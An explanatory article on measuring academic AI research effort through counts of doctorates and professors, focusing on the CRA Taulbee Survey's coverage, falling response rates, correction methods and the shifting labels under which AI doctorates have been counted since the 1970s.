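# Counting academic AI researchers: doctorates and faculty as a measure of research effort since the 1970s

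## What counts of doctorates and professors measure

Academic research effort in artificial intelligence (AI) is the amount of work that people at universities put into the field. Nobody records it directly, so researchers estimate it, mostly from counts of new doctorates and of professors in post. The resulting yearly figures are called an effort series. Some forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, use such a series to work out how much effort has already gone into the field. They measure effort in researcher-years, each equal to one person doing research full time for one year.

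### Researcher-years and calendar years

A forecast based on calendar years assumes that every year contains the same amount of work. Suppose a field had 1,000 full-time researchers throughout its first decade and 4,000 throughout its second. The first decade contains 10,000 researcher-years and the second 40,000, or four-fifths of the total. If a forecaster judges from the results that the field is halfway to its goal, a forecast based on calendar years puts the goal another twenty years away. Measured in researcher-years, 50,000 remain, which 4,000 researchers would complete in twelve and a half years. If the field quadrupled again, to 16,000 researchers, they would need a little over three years.

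This assumes that future researcher-years will produce as much progress as past ones. If each produces only half the past average, the remaining work doubles to 100,000 researcher-years, which would take 4,000 people twenty-five years. That is longer than the calendar forecast, so counting researchers does not by itself make a forecast earlier.

Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick argue for counting inputs in *How Big is the Field of Artificial Intelligence?* (2014), a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They name three inputs that they consider more relevant to AI progress than calendar years: funding, "quality-adjusted researcher years", and computing power. A footnote adds a fourth, theory imported from other fields, such as methods from statistics. They point out that forecasting with these inputs requires knowing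 how much of each it took to produce the progress so far, and in 2014 nobody had good figures.

A quality-adjusted researcher-year is a researcher-year weighted by how good the research is. The post gives no formula for the weights, which are hard to determine but could matter a great deal. Its notes include a passage from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) on the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who found in 1961 that the number of scientists had doubled about every 15 years over the long run. Stricter measures, which counted only higher-quality science, doubled about every 20 years, and looser ones about every 10. At these rates, the looser measures would grow 64-fold over sixty years and the stricter ones eightfold. A plain headcount of AI researchers may similarly overstate the growth of useful effort.

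The three inputs have also grown at very different speeds. Max Roser writes in Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development* (2023) that corporate investment in AI in 2021 was about 30 times its level eight years earlier, while the number of AI publications had only doubled in a decade. According to Stanford HAI's annual collection of AI statistics, the *AI Index Report 2026*, the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024. According to the same report, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022, or about elevenfold over two years.

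Papers disagree about whether researchers are still among the main inputs to AI progress. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) argue that researchers' input is crucial and that its contribution can be estimated objectively, even though computing resources double roughly every two years while patents and publications double every ten. By contrast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) borrows an economic model of how ideas accumulate and replaces the researchers in it with computing for experiments.

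### A tenth of computer science

Muehlhauser and Sinick compared the size of AI with that of computer science on as many measures as they could find, and concluded that AI was about 10% of computer science. Much of the evidence came from Microsoft Academic Search, an index of scholarly papers. About 10% of its computer science publications from 2005 to 2010 were listed under "artificial intelligence". Adding three neighbouring headings (natural language and speech, machine learning and pattern recognition, and computer vision) raised the share to about 20%. The share had been much the same in each five-year period since 1990. The two figures were 8% and 13% for journals, and 10% and 16% for leading conferences.

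Data on funding and prizes gave similar results. The NSF spent $636 million on computer science in 2011, including $169 million for its division for information and intelligent systems, where AI was one of three programmes. The authors guessed that the three shared this money equally, which would give AI $56 million, or 9% of the NSF's computer science spending. They also counted six of the 46 Turing Awards, the leading prize in computing, as awards for AI work, although their own list has seven. They took this share as a hint that research quality in AI was similar to that in the rest of computer science.

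Some measures did not fit with the others. AI had 16% of the authors in the index, or 39% with the neighbouring headings included, partly because one person can publish under several headings. The number of organisations active in AI was 63% of the number active in computer science, or 192% with the neighbouring headings included. The paper calls this a puzzle and gives the measure little weight.

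They had a reason for preferring shares to raw numbers. Write the measured size of AI as *F*₁*Q*₁, where *Q*₁ is the true size and *F*₁ the factor by which the source gets it wrong, and the measured size of computer science as *F*₂*Q*₂. The measured share is then

(*Q*₁ / *Q*₂) × (*F*₁ / *F*₂).

If an index misses 30% of the papers in both fields, each count is 30% too low, but the share is still right because the errors cancel. An error that affects only one field does not cancel, and the organisation figures probably contain such an error. An effort series also has to give numbers of people, not just a share. A forecaster can estimate those numbers by multiplying a reliable count of computer scientists by a tenth, but only for years in which the share is a tenth.

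It is probably wrong for recent years. Stanford HAI classed 40.9% of the world's computer science publications in 2024 as AI. Part of the difference is due to method, since the 2014 figure relied on an index's subject headings, while the newer one comes from software that uses titles and abstracts to sort papers into much finer topics. The 20% figure that included machine learning and computer vision is the fairer comparison, and the share has roughly doubled even from that.

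The post offers much less on growth. Muehlhauser and Sinick state that they did not look into the growth in the number of AI researchers closely enough to make a meaningful estimate, so they give some substitutes. The number of researchers in all fields in the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) grew 3.3% a year between 1995 and 2005, which they call a "very weak proxy". AI publications more than doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995, then grew about 50% every five years until 2010. The NSF budget for information and intelligent systems rose 530% between 1996 and 2011. Over fifteen years, the field would grow to 1.6 times its size at the first rate, 3.4 times at the second (using its later, slower pace), and 6.3 times at the third. That range is too wide to be of much use to a forecaster who wants to know how much of the work is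 recent, which is a reason to count people.

### Where the counts come from

University records are old and regular, so they are the obvious place to start counting. The *Survey of Earned Doctorates*, run for the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics within the NSF, has been an annual census of everyone who earns a research doctorate in the United States since academic year 1958. Companies have published nothing comparable about their research staff. Academic records also identify individuals. A dissertation has an author, a title and usually a named supervisor, so a later researcher who doubts the original label can read the abstract and decide again whether the work was AI. Publication counts share some of these advantages, but one person may write one paper or twenty in a year, and co-authorship habits change.

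Estimates of academic AI effort draw on four kinds of source. Dissertation databases list individual theses by author, title and subject. Government degree statistics cover nearly all the doctorates in a country, sorted by official field codes. Faculty rosters name the professors in post at a given date. The Computing Research Association (CRA) has run the Taulbee Survey annually since 1974 to collect data on degrees, enrolments and staff from doctorate-granting computing departments in the United States and Canada.

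### Degrees, students and professors

These sources count different people, and some count flows while others count stocks. A flow is the number of people who arrive in a year, such as new doctorates. A stock is the number present at a given date, such as enrolled students or professors in post. Stocks can be much larger than flows. In its 2025 survey, CRA recorded 19,052 doctoral students enrolled and 2,198 computing doctorates awarded, although more departments answered the question about enrolment. Researcher-years come from stocks, since everyone present in a year can work in it. A flow must first be converted into a stock by adding each year's entrants and subtracting those who leave.

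A doctorate here means a research doctorate. NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* defines this as a degree that requires a dissertation or an equivalent project and prepares the student to make original contributions to a field. The definition excludes degrees meant mainly for the practice of a profession. PhDs made up 98.5% of the research doctorates earned in 2024.

A postdoc is a person with a recent doctorate in a temporary research post under a senior scholar. The NSF definition, reproduced on the University of Texas at San Antonio's *Research Staff* page, limits both the age of the degree and the length of the appointment to about five to seven years. CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that 38% of the assistant professors departments hired in 2025 came from a recent postdoc and 17% came straight from a doctorate. A count of only students and professors therefore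 omits some people for several years when they do little except research.

Tenure-track faculty are professors who hold, or can earn, a permanent post that normally includes research. In North America they rise from assistant to associate to full professor. "Faculty" alone is too broad a term because it covers many people with other duties. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) found that only 31.8% of faculty members in US higher education held full-time tenured or tenure-track posts in fall 2023. Computing departments also employ teaching professors, who may do no research, and research professors outside the tenure track, who do almost only research. CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* was the first edition to come with formal definitions of these roles. Before that, departments sorted their staff by the labels alone, so they may have drawn the line between professors who do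 research and professors who mainly teach in different places.

Counts of degrees, enrolment and faculty cover different parts of the research workforce. Degree counts include new researchers only when they graduate, after years of research as students. Enrolment counts include students while they are doing that research. Faculty counts cover the people who direct research, choose its problems and raise the money for it. The figures below, which CRA published for 2025, come from matched cohorts, which are fixed sets of departments that reported in every year from 2020 on, so the changes do not reflect differences in which departments responded.

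| Count | Flow or stock | Number in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computer science doctoral students | Flow | 1,446 | −15% |
| Computer science doctoral students enrolled | Stock | 10,056 | +5% |
| Computer science doctorates awarded | Flow | 1,351 | +16.1% |
| Assistant professors | Stock | 1,100 | −6.6% |
| Full professors | Stock | 1,310 | −5.4% |

In 2025 the number of doctorates in academic computing rose by a sixth while the number of professors fell. Both counts can be correct, but they imply opposite changes in research effort. CRA attributes the record number of degrees to the large classes that departments admitted between 2020 and 2022, so the number reflects admissions several years earlier more than effort in 2025. Adding the two counts together would not solve the problem, because a student who graduates in May and starts as a postdoc in September would be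 counted twice.

### What the counts leave out

A headcount shows little about how much research each person does. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international standard for research statistics, therefore defines both a headcount and a full-time equivalent, which adds up fractions of working time. In universities, these fractions are well below one. In its definition guide for the Taulbee Survey, CRA (2025) expects tenure-track professors to spend 40–60% of their time on research and the rest on teaching, committees and other service. At that rate, a hundred professors supply roughly 40 to 60 researcher-years a year. For doctoral students, the fraction depends on how they are funded. A teaching assistantship generally takes at least 20 hours a week away from the dissertation, while research assistants spend similar hours on a laboratory's projects.

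These counts also don't measure quality. Every doctorate counts as one, whether its author founds a subfield or never publishes again, so none of these records gives the quality-adjusted figure that Muehlhauser and Sinick wanted. A researcher could weight people by citations or prizes, but would need to get that data from other sources.

Counts of academics leave out company research, and this gap has widened more than any other. According to Stanford HAI, academia produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and industry 11.5%. Of the models that the research group Epoch AI judged notable in 2025, industry made 87, academia made one, and the two made five together. A count of academics for these years therefore still tracks most of the published literature but misses nearly all the teams that build the leading systems. Counting every doctorate, wherever its holder later works, closes only part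 of the gap, because only 42% of the leading AI authors and inventors whom the Stanford report identifies in the United States hold a PhD. The omission matters much less for the 1970s and 1980s, when AI was largely a university subject.

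## How the Taulbee Survey counts computing doctorates

The Taulbee Survey's totals include AI doctorates, so any error in the totals carries over into an AI count derived from them.

### Origins and changes in coverage

Orrin Taulbee, a mathematician who chaired the computer science department at the University of Pittsburgh, was interested in the job market for new doctorates. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Orrin Edison Taulbee* (1995), he ran an employment register at the field's annual conference, and people used his figures to assess proposals for new doctoral programmes. CRA's *The CRA Taulbee Survey* dates the first survey to 1974. Taulbee ran it until 1984 for the Computer Science Board, CRA's predecessor, and retrospectively collected annual figures back to 1970. CRA's numbering starts with those reconstructed years, so the 2025 edition is the 55th, but *Production and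 employment of Ph.D.'s in computer science—1977 and 1978* describes its surveys as the third and fourth.

The early surveys covered few departments. *Production and employment of Ph.D.'s in computer science—1976* has data from 60 departments that produced doctorates. In the early 1980s Curtis, in *Computer Manpower*, pointed out that Taulbee and his collaborator Samuel Conte surveyed only departments labeled "computer science", so they missed computer engineering departments and students who took a computer science option in a mathematics or business department. A count of early AI doctorates based on these surveys is therefore too low, by an amount Curtis did not estimate.

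Later organisers widened the survey twice. In *The 1986-7 Taulbee survey*, Gries and Marsh (1988) added 22 American computer engineering departments to the 123 computer science departments in the United States and Canada. They reported the new group separately to keep the computer science figures comparable with earlier years. *The 1988–89 Taulbee survey report* announced a plan to merge the two groups within a few years, and by 1993–94 the survey gave a single total for both.

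In fall 2008 CRA added 19 schools of information to the survey, which teach subjects such as information science and information systems. *Computing Degree and Enrollment Trends* (Zweben 2009) reports that the number of doctorates grew 5.7% to 1,877 in 2007–08. Of those graduates, 77 had degrees in information, and the previous year's survey would have missed nearly all such graduates. Without them the total grew 1.4%, so about three-quarters of the apparent growth came from the survey's wider coverage.

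### From a department's records to a published total

For many years CRA sent the survey to a standard list of departments. *1993-1994 CRA Taulbee Survey* (Andrews 1994) reports that CRA mailed the questionnaire each September to all departments on the Forsythe list. *The 1990-91 Taulbee survey report* (Gries and Marsh 1992) defines the list as all departments in the United States and Canada that grant doctorates in computer science or computer engineering. Slides from March 2011 describe the surveyed group as CRA members plus nonmember departments that grant doctorates (Computing Research Association 2011).

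Since 2025, each unit (the department, school or college that answers the survey) has had to register before taking part. According to the user manual, *CRA Taulbee Survey* (2025), the head of the department must fill in a pre-registration form every year, and the answers determine whether the unit receives a link to the survey. The form also names a "data liaison", who forwards each section to one member of staff and submits the finished response. In the 2025 cycle, the main survey was open from October 2025 to February 2026.

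For doctorates, the staff member fills in a spreadsheet with one row per graduate. Each row gives the field of the degree and the graduate's gender, ethnicity, type and place of employment, and primary and secondary research specialties. The specialties allow CRA to publish a figure for AI.

The figures in a single edition refer to different years. The 2025 edition counts doctorates awarded between 1 July 2024 and 30 June 2025 and gives total enrolment for the same academic year, but its figures for new students are for 2025–26. The tables for 1977 and 1978 used calendar years, so combining them with later tables without an adjustment misdates the early figures by about half a year.

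CRA staff then clean the data and publish totals and averages. Reports used to end with a list of participating departments, but CRA stopped naming them in 2024, according to its FAQ, also titled *CRA Taulbee Survey* (2025). Outsiders can therefore no longer check whether a total fell because one large department skipped a year.

The published tables don't always agree. In the 2025 edition, CRA's *Doctoral Programs* chapter gives 2,198 doctorates awarded, but its tables of graduates' employment add up to 2,233. Andrews warned of similar mismatches in 1994 and attributed them to departments giving inconsistent answers to different questions. The difference in 2025 is less than 2%, which is small compared with the effect of missing departments.

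### Totals since 1981

The National Academies' *Computing the Future* gives the survey's totals for each year from 1981 to 1989. For the years before 1985, it relies on a summary Taulbee published in 1986 that goes back to 1970. *2003-2004 Taulbee Survey* (Zweben, 2005) gives the figures from 1992 onward, and the Computing Research Association reported 1,782 doctorates for 2010–11. All the figures below are for the United States and Canada together.

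| Year | Doctorates | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 230 | Computer science only | National Academies |
| 1984 | 256 | Computer science only | National Academies |
| 1985 | 326 | Computer science only | National Academies |
| 1988–89 | 625 | All 129 computer science departments | *The 1988–89 Taulbee survey report* |
| 1992 | 1,113 | Computer science and computer engineering | Zweben |
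| 1993–94 | 1,005 | The same two fields; 92% of departments answered | Andrews |
| 2003–04 | 1,032 | The same two fields; 189 of 229 departments answered | Zweben |
| 2007–08 | 1,877 | Information added; 192 of 264 departments answered | Zweben |
| 2010–11 | 1,782 | All three fields | Computing Research Association |
| 2024–25 | 2,198 | All three fields; figures from 109 of 226 units | CRA |

Some jumps in this series have little to do with research. The total rose 27% between 1984 and 1985, where the National Academies switched from Taulbee's summary to later reports. None of the three federal series in the same table rose by more than about 5% that year, so the change of source may explain part of the increase, although growth stayed fast for several years afterwards.

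The rise from 625 in 1988–89 to 1,113 in 1992 also overstates growth, because only the later figure includes computer engineering. Andrews thought the counts for the few years before 1993–94 were slightly too high because some departments had trouble separating computer engineering from electrical engineering degrees. He concluded that the output of doctorates had in practice been steady during the 1990s.

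The date of the peak depends on which departments are counted. In an older analysis, the Computing Research Association left out computer engineering departments and found that production peaked in 1994–95, at about eight doctorates per department. The association's *CRA Taulbee Trends* (2005) reports a peak of 1,000 to 1,100 doctorates a year in American computer science departments in the early and mid-1990s, which is hard to reconcile with Andrews's total of 1,005 for both fields and both countries. For measuring research effort over time, it is safer to treat the early 1990s as a plateau of roughly a thousand doctorates a year than to rely on the record from 1992.

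The evidence for growth after 2004 is much stronger. Between 2003–04 and 2007–08 the total rose by 82%, while the number of responding departments rose only from 189 to 192. Excluding information degrees and information schools, the average rose from about 5.5 doctorates per department to 9.8.

From 2007–08 to 2024–25 the total rose by only 17%, but far fewer units supplied figures. The average more than doubled, from 9.8 doctorates per responding department to 20.2 per reporting unit. Small departments dropping out of the survey could explain part of that increase, but the published totals probably still understate the growth in doctorates.

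### The falling response rate

In 1988–89, every computer science department on the list took part. The overall response rate was 83% in 2004, 73% in 2008, 64% in 2020 and 50% in 2024, when 157 of 314 units responded.

The response rate went back up to 62% in 2025, although 141 units answered, 16 fewer than the year before. The rate rose because CRA counted 226 units as invited instead of 314. With 314 invited, it would have been 45%. The breakdown below uses the response figures that CRA published with the 2025 survey.

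| Type of unit | Answered in 2024 | Answered in 2025 | Change in number invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| US computer science | 129 of 210 (61%) | 120 of 176 (68%) | −16% |
| US computer engineering | 3 of 38 (8%) | 2 of 15 (13%) | −61% |
| Canadian | 11 of 36 (31%) | 8 of 19 (42%) | −47% |
| Information | 14 of 30 (47%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | −47% |
| Total | 157 of 314 (50%) | 141 of 226 (62%) | −28% |

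CRA has not explained why the list shrank. Pre-registration, which started the same year, may be the cause. If CRA counted only registered units as invited, every unit that ignored the form disappeared from the list. But then 85 units must have registered and submitted nothing, which seems a lot. CRA may instead have removed units that had stopped granting doctorates or never replied. Either explanation would account for the list shrinking most among computer engineering units, which had the lowest response rate in 2024.

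Either way, the higher rate does not mean that the 2025 data are more complete. The doctorate total is less complete than the headline rate suggests, because CRA's table of degrees awarded includes only 109 units, or 48% of the shorter list and 35% of the old one.

### Correcting for missing departments

The simplest approach is to use the raw total, which is 2,198 for 2025. This counts units that did not respond as having awarded none, so the true number of computing doctorates is almost certainly higher. Comparing raw totals between years also assumes that much the same departments answered each time. The total rose by nearly 18% from 2002–03 to 2003–04, from 877 to 1,032, but the number of departments answering also rose, from 173 to 189, so doctorates per department grew by only about 8%.

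A second approach is to scale the total up to a full response. If *R* of the *N* units on the list report *D* doctorates between them, the estimate is

*D* × *N* / *R*.

This assumes that the missing units awarded as many doctorates on average as the others. Henry Walker of Grinnell College made such estimates for 1996–97 to 2002–03 to find out how many new doctoral graduates took jobs at colleges without doctoral programmes. By his count, 177 of 225 departments responded for 2002–03 and reported 877 doctorates. The formula gives 877 × 225 / 177, or about 1,115. Walker's own figure is 1,105, probably because he scaled each type of job separately and rounded the results. He called his figures "rough estimates -- at best".

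Scaling can change the direction of a trend. The raw total of doctorates rose from 852 in 1998–99 to 881 in 1999–2000, but Walker's estimate fell from 1,100 to 1,080. In the second year 11% more departments answered, which more than accounted for the extra doctorates.

The method worked tolerably well when nearly four-fifths of departments responded, since it added only about a quarter to the total. In 2025 it more than doubles the total. That year 109 of 226 units reported, so the estimate is 2,198 × 226 / 109, or about 4,560. Using the 2024 list of 314 units would raise it to about 6,330, a difference of almost 1,800 doctorates due only to the choice of list.

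Both estimates are probably too high. CRA warns that larger and more research-intensive units may report more consistently than others, and its figures support this. The 63 units that reported doctoral enrolment and degrees every year from 2020 to 2025 awarded 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, an average of at least 21 each. The other units that reported computer science doctorates that year awarded 558, an average of at most 17 each. Units that never respond may well award fewer still. An independent count, such as the government's degree records, is a better guide to the true total than scaling up the survey's count at this response rate.

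A third approach is the matched cohort, which tracks the same units over time. CRA adopted it for trends in the 2025 edition, whereas earlier editions added up whichever units responded each year. The cohort's 63 units awarded 897 computer science doctorates in 2020, 1,164 in 2024 and 1,351 in 2025, a rise of 16.1% in the last year and 50.6% over five years. The method gives a growth rate but not a national total, and it assumes that units outside the cohort grew at the same pace.

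That assumption is doubtful, because the cohort has a higher proportion of large units than the full sample. About 24% of its units have more than 100 faculty, researchers and postdocs, compared with 15% of all units that responded in 2025. Units with 25 or fewer make up 6% of the cohort and 16% of all respondents. The cohort has no computer engineering units.

A broader comparison by CRA, which uses every unit that reported a given figure in both 2024 and 2025, offers a partial check. In the 98 units that reported doctorates in both years, the total across all three fields rose 14.4%, from 1,790 to 2,048, close to the cohort's 16.1%.

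The two comparisons give different results for enrolment, though. The number of computer science doctoral students rose 5% in the cohort, while the number in all computing fields fell 2.2% in the broader group of 123 units. Computer science enrolment most likely fell in units outside the cohort, because computer science accounts for 89% of computing doctoral students. If it had also grown 5% in the broader group, the other fields would have had to lose more than half their students to produce the 2.2% fall.

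A matched cohort also works poorly for a series that starts in the 1970s, because it leaves out the graduates of every department that began awarding doctorates after the first year. Taulbee had data from 60 departments in 1975–76, and by 1988–89 there were 129 in computer science alone.

For recent years, a forecaster can apply the cohort's growth rate to the full sample. All the units that reported in 2025 awarded 1,909 computer science doctorates, and multiplying by 897/1,351 gives about 1,270 for the same units in 2020. This estimate leaves out units that did not report in 2025 and applies the cohort's growth to units that may have grown more slowly, but it removes changes caused by different units answering each year.

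### New students and future doctorates

The number of new students has already started to fall. In CRA's cohort, the number of new computer science doctoral students peaked at 1,714 in 2021, dipped in 2022 and recovered before falling 15% in 2025. In the broader group, 119 units admitted 2,982 new doctoral students in all computing fields in 2025, down from 3,419 the year before.

Applications to doctoral programmes in the cohort rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025, mostly because of international demand, so a lack of applicants cannot explain the fall.

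Zweben used a five-year lag to compare new students with graduates, and CRA expects the latest decline to reduce the number of doctorates in the early 2030s. However, the size of an entering class only loosely matches the number of graduates five years later. The cohort's figures imply about 1,230 new computer science students in 2020, fewer than the 1,351 who graduated in 2025. Many of those graduates must have started in other years, unless the two figures come from somewhat different sets of units.

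Even so, student numbers have been useful for predicting whether the number of doctorates would rise or fall. In 2005, Zweben saw that the number of students passing their qualifying exams had risen by 50% in a year, and he predicted record numbers of doctorates. The number of doctorates passed 1,800 within four years. In 2009 he thought production was about at its peak, and the figure for 2010–11 was slightly lower.

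Departments have overestimated how many doctorates they would award. They expected to award 1,350 in 2003–04 and awarded 1,032, or 76% of the forecast. In 2007–08 they awarded 90% of the forecast. In the 2025 survey, 86 units expected to award 2,001 doctorates the following year. If they award a similar share of their forecast as departments did in those two years, the total will be between about 1,500 and 1,800.

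CRA thinks the number of doctorates may now be at or near its peak. The large class that entered in 2021 will not reach the five-year mark until 2026, so the count could stay high for another year or two even as fewer new students enter.

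## How AI doctorates have been labelled since the 1970s

Counts of AI doctorates from the Taulbee Survey depend on the specialty area, or subfield, that departments choose for each graduate. The organisers have rewritten the list of areas several times. AI has shared a heading with robotics, then been listed alone, then shared a heading with machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Departments have also left about a fifth of their graduates without a named area. The count can therefore change without any change in the research.

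### The gap before 1993

The survey included figures by specialty almost from the start. *Production and employment of Ph.D.'s in computer science—1976*, Taulbee and Conte's report for 1975–76, broke degrees down by specialty area. It is unclear how long the survey continued to publish these figures. The abstract of *Production and employment of Ph.D.'s in computer science—1977 and 1978* refers to seven tables but does not mention specialties, and the abstract of *The 1984-1985 Taulbee survey* mentions only the production and employment of new doctorates and faculty.

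An abstract can easily leave out a table, so this proves little. But the breakdown had almost certainly stopped by the early 1990s, because Andrews described the specialty figures for 1993–94 as new. CRA had begun reporting areas of study only that year, as *1994-1995 CRA Taulbee Survey* (1996) confirms. The gap in specialty figures may cover most of the years from 1977 to 1993.

A forecaster could estimate the missing counts of AI doctorates by assuming that AI had a constant share of all computing doctorates. With 230 computing doctorates in 1981, a 10% share gives 23 in AI and a 15% share gives about 35. Under either assumption, AI grows at the same rate as the total, so the estimates can't show whether it grew faster or slower than the rest of computing. Dissertation records are a better source for these years because researchers can reclassify them.

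### AI and robotics together, 1993–2007

CRA revived the question after its 1994 conference at Snowbird, where it became clear that the field needed to know more about students' dissertation subfields. In the first results, the table's row and column totals differed because many departments could not give their graduates' specialties. So many graduates fell under "other" that Andrews suggested refining the list.

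That list had six areas, and CRA expanded it to ten for 1995–96 (Kozen and Zweben, 1998, *1996-1997 CRA Taulbee Survey*). A longer list can change the AI count even if the AI heading stays the same. With only six areas to choose from, departments had to file an unusual dissertation under the nearest match or "other", and the nearest match may sometimes have been AI. The figures for 1993–94 and 1994–95 are therefore not strictly comparable with later ones.

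The share of graduates with an unknown specialty fell from 21.3% in 1995–96 to 19.0% in 1996–97, so departments named an area for 81.0% of graduates instead of 78.7%. This improved the data, but it would also raise the AI count by about 3% even if AI's true share and the number of doctorates had stayed the same.

By 2003–04 the heading was "AI/robotics". Zweben reported that its share had risen that year, but graphics and human–computer interaction was the only area with a reasonably consistent trend over the previous five years.

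This list was last used in 2006–07. CRA's *2006-2007 Taulbee Survey* (2008) counts 201 doctorates under "Artificial Intelligence/Robotics", out of 1,775. Another 422 are in a combined "Other/Unknown" column, which leaves 1,353 with a named area. AI and robotics therefore made up 11.3% of all doctorates, or 14.9% of those with a named area. Comparing the first percentage for one year with the second for another would show a change of almost a third even if the fields' share had stayed the same.

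### The new list of 2007–08

For 2007–08 CRA replaced its nine named areas with nineteen, because it wanted a finer classification with headings that suited the newly added schools of information. Zweben (2009), in *2007-2008 Taulbee Survey*, added that CRA would compare the results with earlier years to see whether the new classification was useful.

The new list had separate headings for "Artificial Intelligence", with 192 doctorates, and "Robotics/Vision", with 63. Vision here means the analysis of images by computer. Counting only "Artificial Intelligence" as the continuation of the old heading gives a 4% fall in a year, from 201 to 192. Including "Robotics/Vision" brings the total to 255, a 27% rise. Zweben evidently combined the two, because he wrote that AI/robotics had overtaken operating systems and networks as the largest area, which is true only of the combined total.

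Neither comparison is exact, because the narrow one omits the robotics graduates whom the old heading included, and the broad one may include vision graduates whom departments had previously filed under graphics. The total number of doctorates also rose, and departments left slightly fewer graduates unclassified than the year before.

CRA also broke up its heading for operating systems and networks, which had 320 doctorates in 2006–07. A year later its two successors, "Operating Systems" and "Networks", had 217 between them, and Zweben reported a decline. But the new list also had headings for security, with 62 doctorates, and for high-performance computing, with 39. The four headings together had 318, so the apparent loss of a third of the field may have come entirely from the new headings.

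### From artificial intelligence to machine learning

CRA's *Taulbee In-Depth* combines data gathered from 2008, the first year of the new list, to 2011. Its table includes 5,535 doctorates. AI was the largest area, with 715 (12.9%), while robotics and vision had 249 (4.5%).

Bizot, in *Expanding the Pipeline*, did the same for 2012 to 2018. The heading was now "Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning", and it accounted for 1,476 of 10,274 doctorates (14.4%). Robotics and vision accounted for 541 (5.3%). AI's lead over the second-largest area also grew, from 20% more doctorates in the earlier period (over networks) to 52% more in the later one (over software engineering).

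The rest of the list hardly changed between the two periods. CRA added computing education and merged two small headings for social computing and computer-supported cooperative work. The main obstacle to comparing the AI figures is therefore the addition of "Machine Learning" to the label, which may have led departments to count graduates under AI whom they had previously listed elsewhere.

Any relabelled doctorates most likely came from databases and information retrieval, which could include data mining (the search for patterns in large datasets), or from theory, which could include the mathematics of learning. The share for databases and information retrieval fell by only about a third of a percentage point, while AI's rose by 1.5 points. Theory's share fell further, from 8.1% to 6.4%, so relabelling could in principle explain all of AI's rise. It probably doesn't, because networks lost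 two points over the same period, and few departments would have filed those graduates under machine learning.

In 2022–23, AI and machine learning made up more than a quarter of the doctorates whose area was known, according to the Computing Research Association, a much higher share than in 2012–2018. The heading had the same name as in Bizot's data, but departments may now use it more broadly. For example, a graduate who trains neural networks to recognise images could fit under either AI or vision, and a department might now be more inclined to choose AI. But even if every robotics and vision graduate in 2012–2018 had been counted under AI, the AI share would have been only 19.6%, so most of the rise since then is probably real.

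Converting that share into a number of AI doctorates requires the total for the year. Inside Higher Ed reported 21,241 doctorates for 2022–23, which cannot be right, since it exceeds CRA's count of enrolled doctoral students in 2025. The 2024–25 total of 2,198 is a rough substitute, and a quarter of it is about 550 AI doctorates a year.

| Years | Heading | Doctorates under it | Share of classified doctorates | Share with robotics and vision | Source |
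|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–07 | AI/Robotics | 201 | 14.9% | No separate vision heading | CRA |
| 2007–08 | AI | 192 | 12.8% | 17.0% | Zweben |
| 2008–2011 | AI | 715 in four years | 12.9% | 17.4% | CRA |
| 2012–2018 | AI/Machine Learning | 1,476 in seven years | 14.4% | 19.6% | Bizot |
| 2022–23 | AI/Machine Learning | About 550, if the total was near 2,198 | More than 25% | Above 25% | Computing Research Association |

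The Computing Research Association (CRA) changed the format again in its 2025 edition. Its *Appendix*, a guide to the redesigned report, explains that the specialties have moved from the traditional employment table to a figure. One chart ranks graduates' primary specialties and another their secondary ones. The accompanying text puts "AI/ML-aligned specialties" first but gives no percentage. The plural suggests that CRA may be grouping several headings, which would make the category broader than the single heading used up to 2018.

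Counting secondary specialties can make the number of AI doctorates appear to grow when it has not, because the older tables counted each graduate only once. Suppose that 30 of 100 graduates have AI as their primary specialty and another 20 have it as their secondary one, perhaps because they used machine learning to detect network attacks. Counting both groups gives 50 AI doctorates, two-thirds more than the old rule would give for the same people. Only counts of primary specialties are comparable over a long series.

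### Standalone AI programmes

Some universities now award doctorates in AI itself, through programmes separate from computer science. CRA first asked about such programmes in 2025, and its *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs* shows that they are still rare at doctoral level. Of 136 units, 119 had no AI doctoral programme and no plans for one. Four housed one, two took part in a programme based elsewhere, and five were planning one. The remaining six chose "other".

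CRA also asked whether units include these degrees in their survey returns. Nine said yes and 44 said no. Only six units reported housing or sharing an AI programme, so most of those that answered "no" must have had none to include, and the split does not measure the share of AI-programme doctorates that the survey misses. Some of the nine that answered "yes" may not have had a programme either, and may have been thinking of AI students on their ordinary computer science programmes.

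Leaving new AI doctorates out of the survey probably has a small effect on the total for now. If six programmes each awarded ten doctorates a year and every unit left them out, the survey would miss 60, or about a tenth of the rough figure of 550. New programmes probably award fewer than ten each. The effect on a single university's count could be much larger. If a university moves its AI students from a computer science doctorate to a new AI doctorate and leaves the new degree out of its return, its AI count falls even though the same students are doing the same work.

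Counts of AI doctorates could also miss people who take doctorates in data science. Three units housed a data science doctoral programme, 11 shared one, and another 16 were at institutions that had one without the unit's involvement. Many of these students may work on machine learning, but only 11 of the 80 units that answered said they included data science doctorates in their returns.

### Vision, language and data mining

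AI has no fixed boundary, so the survey's headings can separate people who go to the same conferences and use the same methods. In Muehlhauser and Sinick's publication data, including the neighbouring fields roughly doubled AI's share. For doctorates, how much including those fields raises AI's share depends on which heading each department used for its graduates.

Before 2007–08, no heading in CRA's list mentioned vision. A department could report a vision doctorate under AI/robotics, because vision is traditionally part of AI, or under graphics, because both fields deal with images. The University of Washington's *Research Areas of Ph.D. Graduates, 1989-1999* grouped computer vision with graphics and animation, and "intelligent internet systems" with databases and information retrieval, while keeping AI as a separate area. The chart doesn't prove how the department filled in the survey,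 but a department that grouped its graduates this way would probably have reported fewer of them under AI than one that treated vision as part of AI.

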